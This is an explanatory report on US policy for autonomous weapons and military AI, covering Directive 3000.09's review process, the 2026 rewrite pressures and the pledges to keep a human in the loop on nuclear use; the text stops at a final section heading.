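# US government policy on military AI, autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear use

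## What has the United States committed itself to, and how binding is it?

The US government has published rules and promises about how far its armed forces may leave decisions on the use of force to machines, and these are stricter for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. On nuclear use, the government has promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person decides. No such rule covers conventional weapons. US policy allows the armed forces to build and use a drone or missile that selects and strikes targets without a person approving each strike, provided that the weapon meets the Pentagon's requirements for design, testing and approval.

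The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, says that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often say it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the current directive to reporters in January 2023, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

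Four documents carry most of the policy.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Subject | Legal rank | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | November 2012, reissued January 2023 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Autonomy in weapon systems | Internal policy, binding on the Pentagon | The Pentagon's leaders, or the President by instructing them |
| Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | Biden administration | Nuclear weapons policy | Statement of one administration's policy | Any later administration |
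| Political Declaration | November 2023 | State Department, with other states free to endorse it | Military AI and autonomy | No force in law | Each endorsing government, for itself |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No force in law | Either government, by abandoning it |

President Trump made "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense by executive order in September 2025, which is why recent presidential orders go to a "Secretary of War". "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

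### How much each document binds

A department directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to everyone beneath it. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other body inside the department. It does not cover agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. The directive is binding on those it covers, but the Pentagon's leadership can rewrite it without a vote in Congress and only has to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Deputy Secretary can also waive the directive's special approval process where the military need is urgent.

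Staff do not always follow internal policy closely, either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (NPR, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, though the directive does require AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. The finding is a reason for caution about internal rules in general, but it does not show that anyone has breached the directive.

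A posture review constrains future policy even less. It records what one administration intends, and the next can replace it or let it lapse. The Arms Control Association notes in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* that the Trump administration repeated the 2022 review's promise in May 2026. Nothing in the review required it to do so.

The Political Declaration and the Biden–Xi statement are not legally binding, because neither is a treaty. A government that went back on either would face diplomatic consequences but no legal penalty.

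A statute holds until Congress amends or repeals it, whatever the president prefers. Congress wrote a version of the nuclear principle into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, for fiscal year 2025. For conventional autonomous weapons, the provisions listed by the Congressional Research Service require only reporting: the Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive, waivers, and the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The standard for human involvement remains in the directive, though a Senate draft of the next NDAA would move some of it into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the draft, which had not reached the Senate floor in June 2026, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without incorporating "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not specify what that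 judgment would consist of.

### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the operator does, with little regard for how sophisticated the software is. The United States defended this choice in a submission to the United Nations, arguing that technical criteria might soon be obsolete and that what matters legally is how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier picks out a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. Software in this class may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, and time the shot, as long as the operator still chooses which targets to engage.

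That choice can cover a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, which makes the boundary harder to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bound such a group must be. The directive's glossary partly answers this by excluding a general class of targets, and also a type, such as one model of tank. The article's stronger example is a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the definition does not settle whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

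An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The familiar examples are defensive, such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that shoots down incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

An **autonomous weapon system** can, once activated, choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Just Security gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. It is not publicly known whether the United States has such weapons, and senior officials have not confirmed that it has developed any or is doing so.

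Diplomats use another term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which has no agreed definition. The US government has classified the same systems differently for different purposes. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, a statement for the US delegation in Geneva, Meier (2016) said that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis are not lethal autonomous weapons. Two years later, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same talks, the United States listed Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx as "defensive autonomous weapon systems". The two statements are compatible, since Meier was defining the scope of a negotiation about future weapons, but a reader who sees only one of them will misunderstand what "autonomous" covers.

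### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person **in the loop** has to decide to attack before the system can act. A person **on the loop** watches and can interrupt, but the system goes ahead if nobody does. With people **out of the loop**, the system selects and attacks targets with nobody deciding or supervising.

The Congressional Research Service matches the loop terms to the Pentagon's classes: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. This is roughly right but wrong in several places, and the directive's definitions do not include the loop terms.

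The directive classifies operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The word "autonomous" in a Pentagon document can therefore refer to a weapon that a human supervises and can stop, or to one that operates without human supervision.

"In the loop" also suggests that a person is present at the moment of attack, but a semi-autonomous weapon does not require this. The class includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The military relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that, when such a missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those the operator chose. The missile searches after the operator has made the decision, and it may be impossible to call back.

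Some weapons could belong to more than one class. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which would put a human in the loop. Just Security concludes from this that autonomy depends partly on what the user decides to let the machine do. The directive takes much the same approach, but as a safeguard, a weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous when the Pentagon works out which approvals it needs, even if its operator usually uses the more cautious mode.

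The directive requires every weapon in its scope, including those that leave humans "out of the loop," to give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. With a fully autonomous weapon, though, there may be no one able to stop a particular engagement in time.

In nuclear policy, the loop is instead the process of deciding whether to use the weapon at all and carrying out that decision. This process depends on **nuclear command, control and communications (NC3)**, which comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of an attack, inform the President and carry out a nuclear order. Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to consent. A promise to keep a human in this loop therefore concerns the steps before and after the President's decision, from the warning that reaches the President to the crews who execute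 the order, and has little to do with how a missile finds its target.

### "Appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

The directive's general standard for conventional weapons, which applies to all three classes, is that a system's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in its 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not for manual control.

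A person can therefore meet the requirement well before the weapon fires. The 2018 paper gives the example of an autonomous weapon programmed to operate only within certain boundaries, such as the grounds of an enemy headquarters. If the whole area is a lawful target, the United States regards using the weapon there as comparable to shelling the area with artillery. A person has judged that force may be used there, but nobody approves the individual strikes.

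Many other governments, and most campaigners, prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a Washington think tank, wrote that operators of existing weapons have enough information to remain legally and morally accountable, and that proper design, testing and training keep the weapons controllable. Many would accept this as what the phrase means, and much of it is in the US directive too. The main disagreement is over when people must exercise control. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that control is meaningful only if a person exercises it at the time of the attack, because the law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can weigh the two long beforehand in a place that is changing quickly.

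The United States addresses this by setting limits on the weapon in advance. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with its commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for fresh instructions. The 2018 paper counts an attack on an authorised target as "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire. Human Rights Watch replies that the value of such limits depends on their quality, which declines the further ahead they are set. That seems right, but how much it matters depends on the case. There is far more time for the facts to change when a drone searches a town for hours than when a gun fires for a few seconds at missiles over open sea.

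The United States has given several reasons for resisting the phrase "meaningful human control". Meier told the Geneva meeting in 2016 that the phrase is subjective and hard to understand, and that people and machines interact throughout a weapon's development and use, not only at the moment of engagement. The first point is weak, since "appropriate" is at least as vague. The 2018 paper makes a stronger argument, that a person can have control without exercising judgment. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but presses the button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike exercises hardly any judgment. Taking control away can also sometimes serve human intentions better. For example, the US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The paper also argues that the law of war treats control as a means of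 protecting civilians and never as an end in itself, and that technology would soon overtake any fixed international standard.

The United States has also repeatedly argued that fixed standards would hamper its forces against adversaries who accept none, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law of war centre at West Point. The US position has hardly changed in ten years. At the March 2026 session in Geneva, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

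The second of those formulas contains the word the United States prefers. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), would accept either formula, because it cares less about the term than about what follows from it. It wants a prohibition on weapons that inherently lack such control. The United States would come no closer to that prohibition by changing its wording, because its standard sets a design requirement and bans no type of weapon.

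The hardest evidence for the US side to answer concerns Lavender, an Israeli AI system that proposed targets in the war in Gaza but was not an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute article recounts reports that operators spent as little as twenty seconds on each target and often simply approved it. The article concedes that Israel's systems and rules of engagement differ from American ones. But the United States said in 2018 that such reflexive button-pressing involves little judgment, if any, and the directive sets no minimum decision time that would rule it out.

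## What must an autonomous weapon pass before the Pentagon can field it?

Directive 3000.09 requires every weapon it covers to meet a design standard, go through testing and get a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before full development begins and again before the armed forces put it into use. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or missiles that an operator steers by laser or wire.

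### What every weapon must show

The Department of Defense supplements the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", with more concrete requirements. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The responsible staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data. The service that owns the weapon must certify that its operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

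Testers must check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. They must also look for "emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody planned. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through a fast-track purchase. Testers must test the weapon further after later software changes, because an update can break a safety feature that used to work.

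The directive sets no pass mark itself, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for getting minimum thresholds established. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and the standard rises with the harm that a mistaken attack could do. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not require the lowest possible risk, because a weapon could reach that only by never firing. This is reasonable as engineering, but it leaves officials to decide how many wrong strikes are acceptable.

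### The two senior reviews

The first review comes before "formal development". For a major program this starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering the actual product. Research before that point needs no senior approval. Three officials must all agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that:

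- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for instructions;
- its way of choosing and attacking targets takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
- the design makes failures unlikely and limits their consequences;
- there are plans for adequate testing and, where the weapon uses AI, for following the Pentagon's AI principles;
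- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place in the review. The officials consider similar questions, but now they need results, not just plans. Testing must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour, and the legal review must be complete. "Fielding" covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Pentagon must review a weapon before using it in war even if it calls the weapon an experiment.

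An approved weapon needs both reviews again if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures. What counts as "substantial" is a matter of judgment, and will be hard to decide for AI that developers retrain often.

Four kinds of weapon skip senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
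- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in great numbers, provided that they target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

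The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The requirement extends to "any successor directive", so rewriting the directive would not end it. But the notice can arrive after the weapon is already in use, and the provision gives the committees no power to stop its use.

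### Three weapons on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for working out which weapons need senior review. Take three that have never had one.

A crew on the ground flies **a remotely piloted drone** and picks every target. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode, so it leaves the chart at the first step and goes through the ordinary purchasing process. It would need senior review if engineers added a mode in which it chose its own targets after losing contact with its crew.

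A ship's gun in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a sailor. That makes it an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review because sailors can stop it, its targets are missiles, and it defends a crewed ship against an attack that leaves little time to react. It would still be exempt on an uncrewed ship if an operator supervised it from elsewhere. It would need senior review if the navy wanted it to select people as targets.

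**A loitering munition that picks its own vehicles.** A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. This one would not be exempt from review, even though vehicles are materiel, because it seeks out targets to attack and the exemptions for lethal autonomous weapons cover only defence. Letting an operator call off the strike would not exempt it either. If the Pentagon develops the munition, it needs approval for both development and fielding. If a company sells it ready-made, only the fielding review appears to apply, since the Pentagon has no development stage of its own to approve. If officials approve it for use against tanks in open desert and the army later wants to use it against trucks in a city, it would probably need another review because both the targets and the surroundings have changed.

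### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Needs no further intervention by "a human operator" | Needs no further intervention by "an operator" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
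| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed platforms and staffed bases, if they do not select humans as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; materiel targets only |
| Loss of communications | An exempt semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing targets | No separate rule, but any autonomous mode ends the exemption |
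| AI | No specific rules | Pentagon's AI ethics principles and responsible AI strategy apply |
| Advisory body | None | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The definition that FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted when the first version came out included the word "human", which has since been removed. The change matters little, though it looks alarming, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so software cannot count as one.

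The change to the waiver also has less effect than it seems to, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text still requires the services to obtain a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. The wider exemption for defensive weapons has more practical effect. A navy that plans to operate many uncrewed vessels can now give them automatic defences without going to the three officials each time.

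The AI principles require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability applies most directly to weapons because it requires the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The working group includes policy, engineering, testing, legal and military staff. It supports the three officials in their reviews and, when a service asks, advises whether a weapon needs a review.

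The update kept the judgment standard and the two reviews, and it added no ban. Garamone (2023) wrote in the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy was unchanged, and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

### A procedure in place of a ban

Human Rights Watch considers the directive inadequate because it wants a prohibition, and the directive's review process can approve any type of weapon.

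Officials reply that the directive was never meant as a ban. Horowitz said one aim of the 2023 update was "clarifying the language to ensure a common understanding" inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Analysts who defend the policy add that it makes the route to approval clearer. Engineers who wrongly believe autonomous weapons are forbidden may never propose one, and those who know the requirements can design weapons to meet them from the start.

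The two sides largely agree about what the text does but disagree about whether a demanding procedure is enough. Under the procedure, officials should refuse a weapon that fails its legal review or leaves its operators too little room for judgment. But the standard is flexible, and the officials all work for the department that wants the weapon. The Pentagon publishes no list of what they have approved or refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are strict.

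### The pressure for a rewrite in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The order limits what vendors may forbid and does not change the directive, which governs the Pentagon's own conduct. But it makes the directive more important, because a strike can be lawful and still break Pentagon policy. Where a vendor can no longer object, that policy may be the only restraint beyond the law.

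The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

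President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The White House wants the new text to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. The memorandum criticizes rival countries for using AI with little regard for human oversight, but it does not tell the Pentagon whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

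No updated directive was public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, and there were no public reports that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it publicly. The 2023 version is the latest one available to the public.

Proposals for the rewrite differ over what is wrong with the present text. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes extending the definition to the software "kill chain", the linked programs that take a military from finding a target to striking it. The directive currently excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets can avoid senior review even if it shapes every strike. Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, was a program of that kind. The proposal addresses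 a real gap, but reviewers would have to deal with software that changes far more often than a missile does.

Just Security would keep the existing classes but tighten their terms, including the loose phrase "specific target group". How the Pentagon defines that phrase could determine which weapons need review. Drones sent after a scattered tank formation would be exempt if the formation still counts as one group; otherwise, they would need the three officials' approval. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, is more concerned about what the Pentagon might remove, and wants the rewrite to protect testing and human judgment. The Pentagon could adopt all three ideas.

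### What Congress may write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. As Liang describes it, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

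The draft would also require that human operators be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The rule on intervention could matter most. The directive allows a fully autonomous weapon that nobody can stop in the middle of an attack, as long as it passes review, but the Senate text, read strictly, would not. A loitering munition that searches for targets beyond radio range might then be unlawful to field unless its designers found a way to keep an operator in contact. Much would depend on the final wording. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize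 uses" of the technology. A separate clause deals with nuclear launch.

The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would largely let the department decide how to address them.

Neither version was law at the start of December. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill the same month in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that the NDAA had "come together" and could pass if it were attached to another bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown,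 Fund Military*) reported a plan to combine it with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text, so it was unclear whether it still included the Senate's weapons rules.

### Who does the checking

The Pentagon has been cutting the office that matters most for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programs and has a seat on the working group. GAO (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, recounts that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He said the office's overhead was slowing the delivery of weapons and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

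The office's civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). This leaves far fewer people to apply the directive's testing rules, which have not changed. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

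AI oversight has a similar shortage. An October 2026 Government Accountability Office audit of the Pentagon's AI guidelines, reported by NPR, found that the department had filled only three of ten oversight posts as of February. Both senior reviews require officials to verify that an AI weapon is consistent with the department's AI principles, and empty posts make that harder to do well. None of this shows that an unsafe weapon has passed review.

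Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to field drones much faster. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize any new combatant command, and the Senate draft would mandate a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

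The directive would apply to the new command as it does to every combatant command, so its commander could not use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions without senior approval. But Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command starts to develop its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to add it to that list.

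## What does the promise of a human in the loop on nuclear use cover?

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) contains the fullest version of the US promise on nuclear use, in a single sentence. It commits the United States, in all cases, to keeping a human "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

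The sentence does not mention AI, so it also covers older kinds of automation. It comes at the end of a paragraph on how the United States avoids launching nuclear weapons by accident or mistake. According to that paragraph, US sensors and procedures give the President enough time to gather information and weigh the options. US forces could also absorb a first strike and still respond, so the President would not have to launch while an attack was under way.

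### The key words

The pledge covers the warnings and advice that reach the President before any decision ("informing") and the people who pass on the order and fire the weapons ("executing"). It also covers an order to stop ("terminate"), such as one recalling bombers already in the air.

The promise covers only "critical" actions, and the review does not list which actions qualify. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives an example of a harmless use: staff at nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with autocomplete. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail is probably not critical to a presidential decision either, but software used to determine whether a radar track is an incoming warhead clearly is. The Pentagon has to judge the cases in between for itself.

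The passage does not define "in the loop". The Arms Control Association borrows a definition from the Pentagon's policy on conventional weapons, under which a human operator must select the targets and authorise the attack. That definition fits a launch order but not a radar warning, because nobody is choosing a target when the warning arrives.

### From the first sensor to the launch crew

The pledge allows satellites to detect apparent missile launches, which only machines can do, and software to filter the signals. On a natural reading, it forbids a system that sends an attack warning to the President without a person checking it. It leaves unclear whether one duty officer who passes on the alarm would be enough.

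Officers then have to assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it came from. AI could help by combining data from many sensors, and the pledge permits this as long as a person makes the assessment. Lin thinks it is unclear whether "the loop" includes this step. The word "informing" makes the step hard to leave out, because few things a President could hear are more critical than whether an attack is under way. But the pledge does not specify how much the officers must be able to check for themselves. They might study the raw sensor data or see only the software's conclusion and a confidence score.

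Next, the President's advisers present options. Much of this work happens in peacetime, when the President approves the guidance for using nuclear weapons and the Secretary of Defense reviews and approves the plans. Planners could use AI to find the best flight path for a cruise missile, or to propose courses of action during a crisis. The pledge appears to rule out replacing the human advisers altogether, but an adviser could still present a list of options that software had drawn up. It is unclear whether the adviser must also consider what the software left out.

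The pledge most clearly rules out software giving the order to use nuclear weapons, since only the President can give it. It also rules out a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. Even if a President had approved such a system in advance, a machine would be executing the decision with no human in the loop. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch.

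The order then passes down a human chain of command, which must get a genuine order to the launch crews and prevent a launch without one. The pledge forbids a system that would launch on the President's order with no crew involved, but it allows machines to transmit the order and check its codes. It sets no minimum number of people and doesn't specify what they must do beyond being present. If software confirmed that an order was genuine and the crew just obeyed it, the crew would be in the loop without having judged anything.

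Some of the danger comes from AI systems that the pledge does not cover. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might believe that a nuclear attack was coming. The pledge would not apply, because the system would have no part in any US nuclear decision. The boundary between nuclear and conventional systems may also become less clear. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which could make a cyberattack on one look like an attack on the other.

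### How the wording has changed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President, proposed a narrower rule in 2021. It recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This rule would cover the order to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning before it or the launch after it.

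The wider formula appeared the next year in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the August conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording is slightly wider than that of the posture review that followed in October. A decision "concerning" nuclear use could include changing targets, for example, as well as starting or stopping nuclear use. The three governments described the promise as consistent with long-standing policy.

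Congress used different wording in section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out the President's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a crew that only failed to object would not satisfy the principle. But the principle applies only to execution and omits the word "informing". Under the section, AI also should not undermine nuclear safeguards by affecting how weapons function or how crews validate messages from their commanders, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs the AGORA database.

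In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode welcomed the section as a historic measure that ensures human control, and read it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. That reading fits the text, but "ensures" is too strong. The section's full title, as given by the Emerging Technology Observatory, begins "Sense of Congress", a form Congress uses to state an opinion without creating a duty that courts can enforce. Only Congress can repeal the section, but it contains little that a president could be sued for breaking.

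The Trump administration returned to the wider formula in May 2026, in its national report to the next NPT conference. In the report, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" "in all cases", both in informing the President's nuclear decisions and in carrying them out. The 2022 sentence also begins with "in all cases", but the new version drops the words "all actions critical to". The administration probably meant only to shorten the sentence. Still, the promise may now be wider, since it is no longer limited to critical actions, and it may also be looser, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the President might be enough to meet it.

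| Text | Warning and advice | The order | Carrying it out | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, 2021 | Not covered | Humans only | Not covered | Recommendation |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Critical actions | Covered | Critical actions | Political statement |
| Department of Defense, October 2022 | Critical actions | Covered | Critical actions | One administration's policy |
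| Section 1638, December 2024 | Not covered | Not covered expressly | "Positive human actions" | Statute, as a sense of Congress |
| Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Political statement |

### What President Trump rescinded

The Biden administration also turned the pledge into an order to government agencies. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited them from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. The ban covered the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, as well as the Pentagon. But it applied only to agencies that used AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human, so an agency whose staff gradually stopped checking a machine's work might not have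 broken it.

Other parts of the framework dealt with that problem. Agencies had to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions, train its operators and reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion too readily. The framework counted AI as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, and software that assesses a nuclear attack would seem to qualify. Agencies also had to warn readers when intelligence analysis was based solely on AI.

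NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes the framework as a subsidiary document that Biden's memorandum called for. The rescission therefore almost certainly removes the framework's explicit ban and its rules on automation bias.

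This does not mean the United States has abandoned the principle. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, and officials must carry it out consistently with the law, which includes section 1638. The administration had repeated the pledge weeks earlier in a report to the NPT conference, and that report is not guidance under Biden's memorandum. NSPM-11 also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which fits poorly with a machine giving orders.

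The ban could also return in another form. The White House gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex on sensitive issues. Either could contain a nuclear rule, but if the rule is in the annex, the public might never see it.

### What Congress may ban

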